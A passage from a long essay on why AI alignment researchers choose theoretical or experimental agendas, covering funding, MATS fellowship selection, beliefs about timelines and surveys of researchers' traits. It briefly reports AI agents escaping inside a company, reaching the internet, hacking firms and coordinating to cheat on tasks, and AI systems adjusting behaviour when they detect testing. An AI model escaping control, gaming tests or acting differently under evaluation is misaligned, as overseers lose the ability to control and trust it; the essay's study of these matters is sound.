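The venues overlap much more. Theorists have ILIAD, but they and their critics argue on the same forums. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, having an alignment job is not enough to join the Alignment Forum. Researchers must also win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on its parent site, LessWrong. This requirement separates insiders from outsiders, whichever approach they take.

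Some direct evidence links researchers' backgrounds to their standards of evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents rated how useful various methods would be for addressing four risks, including human extinction and the erosion of people's skills. Some methods involved human participants, such as testing a remedy with users, and others did not, such as an automated benchmark. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated the methods with human participants 0.74 points higher than those without. The gap was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers.

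The groups largely agreed about how severe the risks were, so their views of the risks can't explain why they valued different evidence. We would expect this if people learn their standards of evidence from their discipline. But a few interviewees disliked the "messiness" of data from people, which sounds more like taste. The survey also compares technical researchers with people in governance, ethics and social science, and these groups probably differ more than theorists and experimenters do.

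The interviews suggest that workplaces can change which research people do without changing which research they admire. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks, planned to make the doctorate look like ordinary AI research while fitting in the work that seemed important. A woman in a very theoretical group avoided studies with human participants because she expected colleagues to think less of her for doing them. Their jobs would predict their output quite well but would be a poor guide to which research they think promising. As Bo and colleagues acknowledge, people who volunteered for interviews were probably already interested in studies with human participants, so they may have met more resistance than most researchers.

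### Access, money and jobs

Theorists need little equipment, but experiments on the most capable models require access that is mostly limited to their developers. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the publication Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on such models, although some employees report having little more access than academics. Companies can influence what their researchers study. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers, and said people avoid projects they may not be able to publish. Newcomers can still run smaller experiments elsewhere, such as at MATS, which gives each fellow $24,000 for computing.

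Funding is concentrated too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of its staff, lists three projects Coefficient Giving has funded: 80,000 Hours, which publishes a popular career guide; BlueDot Impact, which runs an introductory course; and MATS, a leading fellowship. This alone does not mean that the funder steers people towards experiments.

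Academics also respond to funding and to demand from students. The language researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the demand for advisers had pushed some of their colleagues into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. They also explained that "funders need grant recipients."

Employers' preferences are easier to see. MATS staff interviewed 31 researchers, funders and other leading figures for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), and described three types of researcher. Connectors develop original ideas that link theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each one. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators. These types don't correspond to the formal, empirical and conceptual approaches. MATS calls Christiano a connector, for example, and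 thinks most connectors can design and run experiments.

Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted iterators, because they had a backlog of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted them too, since most such groups pursue the ideas of the one connector who founded them. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers. One of the report's main contributors later said many interviewees had asked for about 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers and one or two connectors. A commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

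MATS was receiving applications from many more aspiring connectors than employers seemed to want, so it planned to favour iterators in its intake. This is good evidence that workplaces influence the choice, because the training programme adjusted to the available jobs rather than to what applicants hoped to do. The report also says there were few openings for theoretical research with little connection to current AI methods. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals in a few established directions to proposals in many speculative new ones.

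Workplaces can also create a correlation between temperament and agenda. Several interviewees at growing organisations thought that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, and they hired people who could compromise. If they are right, their teams would have a typical temperament even if temperament had no effect on which agenda people wanted to pursue.

John Teichman's follow-up for MATS, based on 23 more interviews in late 2025, found that technical organisations still preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI does more of the routine experimental work. Senior researchers with time to supervise were scarce, so employers relied mainly on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a trusted colleague who had. They found this more informative than credentials, interviews or publications. A first mentor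 can therefore affect a researcher's job prospects long after their first project ends.

### Getting a mentor

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18. For the empirical track, the programme calculated a score for each applicant who passed the first screening. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* gives the formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

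Technical execution was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so mathematics made up 7% of the total score (0.35 × 0.20) and the two kinds of engineering made up 28%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen mentors, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. Two equally good researchers could therefore differ by up to 20% of the maximum score (0.50 × 0.40) only because of what they had worked on before.

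Mentors then chose among the remaining applicants. MATS (2026) found that interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills. Mentors working on oversight and control, which aims to limit the harm a misaligned model could do, cared more about software engineering and soft skills. This fits the suggestion that the empirical approach contains more than one culture.

Some of this filtering may have little to do with who does good research. Across three cohorts, a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one on a coding test 70–78% of the time. But among those admitted, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later evaluations. This may be partly because admitted applicants' scores vary less than those of the whole applicant pool, which weakens any correlation. Still, the test may have kept some people out of experimental work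 who would have been good at it.

Of the 108 people who accepted offers, 40 went to their first-choice mentor or group of mentors, and 24 went to one they had ranked fourth or lower. A fourth choice may still involve the same kind of research, so we can't tell from these figures how many people changed approach. But some applicants clearly spend their ten weeks on a different agenda from the one they would have preferred. Mentors also differ in how much choice they leave fellows. In one MATS group studying scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals, the mentors set the general direction. Anthropic's mentors pitch several projects, and fellows have about a week to try them out before submitting their preferences.

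Fellows who do well can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants received one. According to MATS, 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. A ten-week fellowship can thus lead to a career, though some of those alumni may have since left their first mentor's approach.

### The streetlight

John Wentworth's postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), argues that such pressures add up across a field. It starts from an old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where the light is. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers do the same, working on tractable problems instead of the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He largely takes this for granted and asks how it happened.

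His main explanation is selection. Alice and Bob, two invented newcomers, get short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model's answers to accurately reflect the information it has learned. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she has made no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying. Neither outcome requires a particular temperament or a change of mind about what matters most.

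The effect can be large. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on tractable ones, and that after each grant 40% of the first group continue, compared with 80% of the second. After two grants, 8 people (50 × 0.4 × 0.4) would still be working on hard problems and 32 (50 × 0.8 × 0.8) on tractable ones. Four fifths of the field would be doing tractable work.

This model explains why theorists are rare better than it explains why Tom is one of them. The eight who remain may have had longer grants or more useful mathematics, or they may be less bothered by being stuck. One commenter on the postmortem argued that this kind of research requires a willingness to remain confused, citing Einstein, who took about ten years to get from his first inkling to a result. Temperament could then determine who keeps doing theory when institutions make it hard to continue.

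Wentworth adds two explanations. An AI company's chief executive who wants to be first to build advanced AI will tend to endorse whichever safety thinker's views allow it. Newcomers who meet a problem with no obvious starting point tend to flinch, return to something easier, and justify the switch afterwards. He thinks people with the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc flinch less because they can see where to start. He would recruit more of them and have them form a mostly separate community, in effect deliberately creating a second epistemic culture.

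Some of the replies support him from experience. One researcher said they had spent too long pursuing publications and would have stopped sooner without short-term grants, which required visible progress. Another remembered people saying openly, years earlier, that the real problems were too hard and that "I must eat and have friends". These are anecdotes, but the first is a researcher's direct account of how funding affected their work.

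Other replies dispute Wentworth's facts. He mainly blamed effective altruist clubs at universities for recruiting ordinary undergraduates. A commenter with figures from MATS replied that undergraduates had made up only about 20% of its scholars over the previous four or so programmes. The commenter added that student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants, after personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours.

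Most of the argument was about whether tractable problems are the wrong ones to work on. One commenter compared Wentworth to the language researchers who insisted that neural networks were missing the essence of language, then had to concede a good deal as the networks improved. Another called theoretical work on agents "a castle in the clouds" and thought the field's greatest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. A third pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are hard, so a person who refuses to switch to easier problems may spend years on the wrong one. Grants that reward visible progress would favour experimenters whoever is right, so the dispute matters little for predicting who works on what.

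The more serious difficulty is that other causes could produce the same drift. A later reviewer thought the postmortem was mostly the complaint of someone who likes physics-style approaches and finds that the average alignment researcher has different taste. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of forum discussions about AI risk, found that their focus moved from what is theoretically possible towards what is demonstrably real, as one would expect when more capable models are available to study. One commenter argued that anyone who expects advanced AI within about five years should work within current methods, because AI companies would not adopt a new paradigm in time. A researcher who believed that would have reason to run experiments even if every funder preferred theory.

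## The case that beliefs about the problem guide the choice

Someone who runs experiments because they expect advanced AI within five years is relying on a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. When researchers explain their agendas, they keep returning to four factual questions: whether dangerous failures will appear early enough to study, whether findings on present models carry over to stronger ones, how much time remains, and how far theory can get in that time.

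### Engineering and Philosophy

In 2022, Jacob Steinhardt described two broad sets of beliefs about the problem. People with the Engineering worldview start from existing systems and worry about problems that are already serious or look likely to grow. People with the Philosophy worldview start from the extreme case of very advanced systems and take thought experiments seriously, even ones that would be absurd for any current system. Both groups think that AI systems with the wrong objectives are a problem, the first because of cases like Facebook's recommendation algorithm and the second because of abstract arguments about superintelligence.

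Steinhardt started out mostly on the Engineering side but came to think that this approach undermines itself. Engineers extrapolate trends, and one trend is that larger systems behave in ways that extrapolation didn't predict. In 2020, for example, the language model GPT-3 turned out to be able to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. In 2021, researchers found that a small network could memorise its training problems within about 1,000 steps but need up to a million to learn to solve new ones. Steinhardt concluded that machine learning researchers pay too little attention to thought experiments, though he also thought that philosophers underrate data. His work has remained closely tied to experiments, and in 2024 he co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI models.

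### Whether failures will appear early

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit long known for mathematical work on alignment. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) reviewed about a dozen research plans and found that most did not address the problem he expects to be fatal, which he calls the "sharp left turn". In this scenario, an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas, but its good behaviour does not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, and instincts such as hunger served that end fairly well until people became clever enough to invent birth control. A scientist who had scanned the brains of earlier primates might have understood their vision quite well and still been unprepared for their descendants' abstract mathematics.

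Soares therefore expects little warning from present models. Some colleagues told him they would reconsider if language models proved strangely hard to train on ethical questions. He replied that his view doesn't predict that difficulty, or much other early evidence beyond what people already had.

Paul Christiano disagreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He accepted that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, when a mistake would be irreversible, but denied that they can learn nothing from experiments before then. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI might pretend to be aligned and so conceal its other problems. Christiano answered that researchers can study this deception in advance. He argued that if they can't solve it, the other problems hardly matter, and if they can, they will be able to see the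 other problems and work on them.

Some serious failures have since appeared early. In a review of the year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Researchers can study these failures, as Christiano expected. But Soares could reply that none of these agents had been through a sharp left turn, and he has not become more hopeful. Gioino (2026) reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

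### Whether findings carry over

An early failure is useful only if what researchers learn from it still holds later. *Disagreements about Alignment*, an essay on why the field lacks a consensus, describes a spectrum of opinion on whether such lessons carry over. At one end is the view that anyone who can align a weaker system can align a human-level one, so the field could settle its arguments by experiment, as other sciences do. At the other is the view that success with a weaker system is no evidence that a human-level one can be aligned. The essay calls this disagreement perhaps the field's biggest barrier to consensus.

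Soares's exchange with Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman shows how people can agree about an experiment and disagree about its relevance. Armstrong and Gorman's team trained a classifier on labelled pictures of faces with words written on them. The expression and the word always matched, so the classifier could learn to use either. The team then gave it unlabelled pictures in which they didn't match, such as a smiling face with the word "SAD". They wanted the classifier to detect that two rules fitted its labels and prompt a person to say which one was meant. Armstrong hoped to extend this to more capable systems, so that an AI's goals would be updated whenever its understanding of the world changed.

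Soares thought the technique was worth having but saw little connection between it and directing an AI that had become far more capable. His colleague Rob Bensinger said the two problems were as different as building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. Armstrong did not dislike theory. He said that philosophy and mathematics had been useful over many years of work but had run their course for now, and that experiments would now lead to better theory.

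Steinhardt argued more generally that findings carry over. In 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a neural network misreads them. Nine years later, after large changes in how people built and trained networks, he knew of no network that was immune, and the best partial remedy had not changed. He also cited the biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Many of their colleagues thought these viruses too simple to be informative, but the work helped found molecular biology. One reader objected that those biologists already knew a good deal about humans, whereas aliens who had seen only bacteria might conclude that intelligent life on Earth reproduces by splitting in two.

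Christiano expects findings to carry over because developers keep training an AI as its abilities gradually grow, so they can keep correcting it. He compared this to breeding humans for friendliness, which he thought would probably work across the present range of human ability but might fail far beyond it. One of his recent observations is less encouraging for experimenters. In a November 2026 lecture, he said that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

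### How much time theory needs

In 2022, Soares also distinguished research that many people can do at once from research that has to happen in sequence. Suppose alignment needs 25 years of sequential work and advanced AI is 26 years away. If AI arrives two years sooner, there are only 24 years left, and hiring more people won't help. He thought observing how models behave is fairly easy to divide among many researchers, but developing a theory of how minds work is harder to divide because it may depend on one person spending years rethinking the basic concepts.

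This is a reason to start on theory early, but if only a few years remain, it becomes a reason to doubt that researchers can finish in time. Soares estimated that the theoretical work he liked best would take about a century at the pace of the previous decade. He wanted many more people to try it but did not want humanity to rely on it.

In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist whose work MIRI has supported, argued that AI still lacked several important properties of human thinking and that finding them would take breakthroughs. She therefore expected advanced AI later than either Christiano or Yudkowsky did. She was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because of the extra time and partly because she had faith in her own agenda.

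Recent estimates of the time left are much shorter. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview, records Christiano's view that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Christiano also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. He still heads ARC, which does mathematical research, but he also hopes that AI systems will themselves work out how to solve alignment during a rapid burst of progress, and theory that would take people decades might take them much less time. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, the evidence that changed Christiano's view included hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. These results suggest both that there is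 little time left and that theory could move faster.

Faster mathematics may not be enough, though, because someone must still decide which theorems matter. Kosoy warned that formal goals may be much easier to specify for research on making AI more capable than for alignment research, so AI might speed up alignment research less.

The time available also depends on politics. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts two plans. The first is a global pause on AI development, ideally lasting decades. The second is a fallback in case a pause fails, in which the most safety-minded companies spend whatever lead they have, perhaps two months or six, on alignment research with AIs that are almost superintelligent. Decades would suit slow theoretical work, while a few months would suit methods that are ready to use. Two researchers could therefore agree on every technical question and still choose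 different agendas because only one of them expects a global pause.

### Which answers lead to which approach

The table below gives the approach that each combination of beliefs most naturally supports.

| What a researcher believes | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Failures will appear early, and lessons from them will carry over | Empirical work |
| Lessons from weak systems won't carry over, but there is time for theory, or AI will speed it up | Formal work |
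| Experiments won't reveal the worst failures, but careful argument can identify them | Conceptual work |
| Lessons won't carry over, and there is too little time for theory | Campaigning to stop or slow AI |

These beliefs tend to come in sets. Kosoy called the two main camps "Prosers" and "Poets". Prosers, such as Christiano, are more optimistic, expect gradual progress, and value experiments. Poets are more pessimistic, expect sudden jumps in ability, and value solving problems on paper before they appear in real systems. She counted herself a Poet and at first called Yudkowsky a typical one.

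Yudkowsky objected in the comments. He doesn't think that experiments on weak systems will solve alignment, but he doesn't expect theory to solve it either. He wants humanity to "back off" and make people more intelligent before it tries again. He belongs in the last row of the table, as does Soares, who now mostly argues publicly against building superintelligence. If a survey found both men deeply sceptical of experiments, it would be wrong to infer that they spend their time proving theorems.

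Christiano is a different kind of exception. He argued in 2022 that researchers can learn a lot from trial and error, which seems to favor experiments. But he also said that his own research was about cases in which almost every factor works out badly, although he thought much of humanity's chance of survival came from easier ones. To predict his agenda, a forecaster would need to know which possible futures he was trying to prepare for, as well as how likely he thought each one was.

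### A worked choice

Some invented numbers show how a belief can settle the choice. Suppose that empirical work has a 0.40 chance of succeeding if dangerous failures appear early and 0.05 if they don't, while formal work has a 0.10 chance either way. If p is the probability that failures appear early, the overall chance for empirical work is

0.40 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.35 × p

This equals 0.10 when p is 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14%. If we ignore the benefits of having people spread across agendas, a researcher who puts the chance of early failures above that should run experiments, and one who puts it lower should do theory.

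These figures are for someone equally good at both. A person who is three times as good at formal work might have a 0.30 chance of succeeding at it, and their choice would change at 0.25 / 0.35, or about 71%. Careers advisers use the term "personal fit" for how well a kind of work suits a particular person. Fit depends on both skill and temperament, since people will probably get further with work they enjoy. Temperament can therefore affect a choice without bias or self-deception.

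Beliefs about time also change the result. If theory has only an even chance of finishing before advanced AI arrives, the gifted theorist's 0.30 falls to 0.15 and the turning point falls from 71% to 29%. For the person equally good at both, 0.10 falls to 0.05, and formal work is never the better choice.

In the original example, anyone who puts the probability of early failures between 14% and 71% should choose according to fit. If most alignment researchers were in that range, a measure of fit could predict their agendas better than their beliefs would, even if they all reasoned perfectly. If most were nearly certain one way or the other, fit would add almost nothing to the prediction.

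But fit is a reason only for the person who has it. At p = 50%, a gifted theorist has a 0.30 chance of success with theory, compared with 0.225 for empirical work. The gifted theorist should therefore do theory but advise people without the gift to run experiments. Theorists who tell everyone to do theory need another argument, either about the problem or about how few people are working on theory.

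### The 2025 priorities survey

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, mostly authors of important papers in those areas, and 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The first, for importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion. The second, for tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" was the product of its two average ratings.

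| Area | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Evaluating deception and scheming | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

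Six of the ten areas that respondents rated most promising involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and theoretical areas were mostly near the bottom. But the lowest-rated theory was traditional machine learning theory, such as the study of why very large networks don't overfit, so those ratings are a poor guide to what respondents thought of work like ARC's.

Eliciting latent knowledge, which Wentworth's invented newcomer Alice failed to solve, is a better guide because ARC has worked on it. Raters considered the problem important but were much less sure that $10 million would produce progress in two years. These doubts about tractability fit the idea that researchers avoid such work because of their beliefs about time and progress, not because they think the problem is trivial. Security work had even larger gaps between importance and tractability ratings, the largest being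 for controlling access to models, so a low tractability rating doesn't simply reflect a dislike of abstraction.

The two-year horizon puts slow research at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who expects theory to produce results in ten years could rate it as intractable in this survey and still spend their life on it. The samples are also tiny. With four raters, a one-point change in one person's answer moves the average by 0.25. Because the survey asked people to rate areas they knew well, we can't tell whether they chose those areas because they seemed promising or came to find them promising after working on them.

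Poll questions about the underlying disagreements are hard to word precisely. In one poll, a panel of 15 alignment researchers answered questions about whether benchmarks will become useless because models detect when they are being tested, and whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. A reader who wanted to take part said his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on the definitions, such as whether "useless" applied to 90% of benchmarks or 99.9%. Differences in how respondents interpret the questions would add noise to their answers and make beliefs look like worse predictors of agendas than they are.

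### Temperament in prior beliefs

The worked choice doesn't explain where a person's value of p comes from. The evidence is indirect, so p depends a lot on what the person already found plausible, which temperament could affect. Steinhardt came close to saying this when he suggested giving data and philosophy roughly equal weight, depending on a person's inclinations, and put his own split at 70 to 30 "since I love data". Christiano likewise thought that most of Yudkowsky's pessimism about interpretability came from general intuitions rather than arguments.

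The beliefs also cluster a little suspiciously. A commenter on Kosoy's review expected gradual progress until AI can do research on its own and a sudden jump after that, and pointed out that the reasons for the two expectations are unrelated. If people's answers to questions with little logical connection go together, something else may be connecting them, such as a taste for tidy theories or for data, or a shared set of friends and forums. Kosoy's own explanation is that beliefs about the speed of progress come first and many of the other disagreements follow from them.

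One reply is that people with a lot in common can still disagree sharply about research. Christiano began his list of disagreements with Yudkowsky with 19 points on which they agreed, including that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity and that many alignment projects avoid the main difficulties. Both men have worked on abstract theory. They differ on experiments mostly because they disagree about specific claims, such as whether AI will make a sudden leap that earlier training can't prepare it for. Their views on that leap would predict which of them defends experiments better than their taste for abstraction would.

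A second reply is that a belief can come from temperament and still respond to evidence. Suppose Tom's temperament leads him to start with a 10% belief in early failures, while Ines's leads her to start at 70%. They then learn something that is three times as likely if failures appear early as if they don't. Tom's odds go from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9, or 25%, and Ines's go from 7 to 3 up to 21 to 3, or about 88%. They are still as far apart as before, but Tom has passed the 14% mark. If he is equally good at both kinds of work, he should now run experiments, even if his starting belief came from temperament.

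If Tom is three times as good at theory, however, he should switch only when he thinks the chance that failures appear early is above 71%. Starting from 10%, he would need evidence more than 22 times as likely if failures appear early as if they don't. The Forecasting Research Institute has studied whether people with opposed views on AI risk change their minds, but a change of mind need not lead to a change of agenda. A theorist who read the news from the summer of 2026, revised his beliefs sharply, and went back to his proofs might look stubborn to his colleagues even though he had made the right choice given his beliefs and abilities.

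## What surveys of alignment researchers show about traits and agendas

The most direct test of whether alignment researchers' traits correlate with the agendas they favour is a survey that the company AE Studio ran in early 2024. *Survey for alignment researchers*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, offered each researcher who completed the survey a $40 donation to an AI safety organisation and a personal report comparing them with the rest of the field. About 125 researchers took part.

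The questionnaire measured the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions) and three moral foundations: traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Shorter scales covered risk-taking, self-control, optimism, communal orientation and how much people discount future rewards. Respondents then gave their opinions about alignment and guessed how the community as a whole would answer.

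Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that alignment researchers were on average more neurotic, open, conscientious and extraverted than the general public. But a trait that two researchers share can't explain why they chose different agendas, so we need to compare alignment researchers with each other. The comparison with the public is also shaky, because the baseline scores seem to come only from people in Brazil, while the researchers were mostly men under 30.

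### What respondents favoured

Respondents rated several kinds of research on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising". They gave the highest ratings to understanding existing models through evaluations and interpretability, followed by attempts to control a model's behaviour, for example by removing deception or making its goals more robust. They rated getting AI to solve alignment lower, and theory lowest. Theory included provably safe designs and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction).

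They also predicted this ranking accurately, although they misjudged their colleagues on other questions. For instance, most did not expect human-level AI within five years but thought most of their colleagues did. Some respondents may have rated research highly because they knew their colleagues admired it.

Other samples gave a similar ranking. In a comment on AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, someone writing for MATS said that applicants and interested mentors for summer 2024 had ranked the same kinds of work in much the same order. About a year after AE Studio's survey, respondents to a survey by O'Brien and colleagues also tended to rate practical evaluation and monitoring as more promising than theory. Most of the people invited to that survey had written important papers, so the preference for empirical work isn't limited to people who answer surveys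 on LessWrong.

More recent surveys have asked about opinions but apparently not about personality. In February 2026, organisers of a meeting of AI safety leaders asked attendees about the risk from AI, when human-level AI would arrive and how to divide resources. The median estimate among 59 respondents was a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, and had given them memos promoting those ideas to read before the poll. If so, beliefs would look like poor predictors of agendas in this survey, because the guests' beliefs would differ too little to explain much. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* belongs to a monthly series that could track changes in opinion, though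 its panel has only 15 researchers.

Another problem is the breadth of AE Studio's "theory" category. MATS's comparison put agent foundations, which is mostly mathematical work on idealised agents, in the same category as cooperative AI, some of which is experimental. A trait that attracts people to only one of these fields would correlate weakly with the rating for the whole category.

### Predicting opinions with a random forest

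Berg and colleagues tried to predict respondents' opinions from their trait scores using a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a person's scores, such as whether liberty is above 3.5 and then whether openness is below 4, ending in a guess about that person's opinion. To build each tree, the software draws a random sample of respondents and considers a few randomly chosen traits for each question. The forest predicts whichever answer most trees give.

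The team gave rarer answers more weight, because a random forest can otherwise score well by nearly always guessing the most common answer. They report that traits predicted positions on alignment questions significantly better than chance. They show the accuracy only in a chart, with a dotted line for chance, and don't say whether they tested the forest on people outside its training data.

That omission matters because a forest can come close to memorising its data. If 125 people answered a question by tossing a coin, a forest of fully grown trees could reproduce nearly all their answers, because hardly any two people would have identical trait scores. It would still get only about half the answers right for new people. Researchers usually guard against this with cross-validation. They train the forest on, say, 100 respondents, test it on the other 25, and repeat with different groups until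 they have tested it on everyone.

Berg and colleagues may have tested their random forest on people whose answers were not used to train it, without mentioning that they did. The project's code repository, *alignment survey dashboard*, contains the anonymised answers and the code for the analysis tool, so other people can rerun the test. Until someone publishes accuracy figures for people outside the training data, the forest's success is weak evidence that traits predict opinions.

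Even those figures would need a baseline for comparison. More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so someone who knew nothing about their traits could be right more than 60% of the time by always guessing "support". Accuracy can also vary widely by chance in a small sample. If a question had two equally common answers, random guesses for 125 respondents would be between about 41% and 59% correct in 95% of attempts.

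The team also ranked the traits by how much they contributed to the random forest's predictions. Liberty, which includes opposition to government control, was the most useful trait for predicting support for a pause. This makes sense, since governments would probably have to enforce a pause, but supporting one isn't a research agenda. For predicting ratings of work on controlling AI, the most useful trait was the respondent's self-control. Berg and colleagues call this intriguing, but it could easily be a coincidence, because some trait always ranks first, even if none of them helps predict new people's answers.

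### Impatience and support for theory

The survey's one reported correlation between a trait and support for theory concerns discounting. The questionnaire offered choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. Psychologists usually summarise such choices with a number, k, using the formula

value today = amount / (1 + k × delay)

If someone values $100 in 100 days the same as $50 today, k is 0.01 per day, since 100 / (1 + 0.01 × 100) = 50. A higher k means the person is less willing to wait.

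Respondents with a higher k gave more support to theory (r = 0.19, p = 0.03). If there were no real link, about 3% of samples this size would show a correlation at least this far from zero in either direction. Discounting accounts for 3.6% of the variance in support for theory (0.19 squared). With 125 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.015 to 0.35, so discounting could account for almost none of the variance or as much as about an eighth.

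That interval assumes the data aren't heavily skewed, and these data probably were. More than 70% of the researchers had extremely low discounting, so fewer than 40 people supplied most of the variation in k. A few impatient respondents who happened to like theory could have produced much of the correlation.

The direction of the correlation is also surprising, because theory can take years to produce results and we might expect it to appeal to patient people. Berg and colleagues suggest that people who discount the future may feel less urgency about alignment, and so be happier with work that has no immediate use. That is possible, but a negative correlation would have been just as easy to explain, since patient people may not mind waiting for a theorem. Financial need could also explain the correlation. Students and junior researchers may take the smaller sum because they need it now, and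 they may also be freer to pursue theory than people in company jobs.

### How many correlations chance would produce

A p-value of 0.03 is weaker evidence when a survey allows many possible correlations. The write-up describes at least 13 trait measures: the Big Five, the three moral foundations, and scales for risk-taking, self-control, optimism, communal orientation and discounting. It also reports ratings for four kinds of research and at least 11 other opinions, such as whether the field is on track to solve alignment. Pairing each trait with each rating or opinion gives at least 13 × 15, or 195, correlations.

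If no trait were linked to any opinion, each of the 195 trait-opinion pairs would still have a 3% chance of a result at least as strong as the one for theory. We would expect about six such results (195 × 0.03). If we treat the pairs as independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97^195, or about 99.7%.

| Pairs considered | Number of pairs | Expected results with p ≤ 0.03 | Chance of at least one |
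|---|---|---|---|
| Each trait with support for theory | 13 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Each trait with each of the four kinds of research | 52 | 1.6 | 79% |
| Each trait with every opinion | 195 | 5.9 | over 99% |

The last column is only approximate because the traits overlap, as do the opinions. Which row applies depends on what the team would have reported. If they were interested only in theory from the start, the probability of getting a result this strong by chance was about one in three. If they would have reported a link with any of the four kinds of research, finding no link would have been surprising even if only chance were at work.

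The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment for multiple tests, divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 52 tests, the threshold becomes about 0.001, and a correlation among 125 people has to reach roughly 0.29 to pass. The correlation for theory falls far short of that.

AE Studio's survey was too small to reliably detect or rule out effects of the size that earlier work suggests. Among the psychologists, the largest correlation between a trait and a view was 0.18. A survey of 125 people would detect a true correlation of that size only about half the time, even without any correction. Berg and colleagues describe the project as exploratory and want more tightly controlled studies to follow it.

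### Arguments about the sample

One commenter on the longer write-up had started the survey but given up. They found it long, did not want to answer some of the required questions, and doubted that a little-known for-profit company would attract a useful sample. They guessed that the people who finished were more junior and less involved in the field, and that they valued their time less.

AE Studio's team replied that about 80% of the respondents were receiving funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Respondents' employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research, and 18% of respondents led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The team added that a $40 donation for 15 minutes worked out to about $160 an hour. For a respondent who timed themselves at 30 minutes, including the optional questions, the rate would have been $80 an hour.

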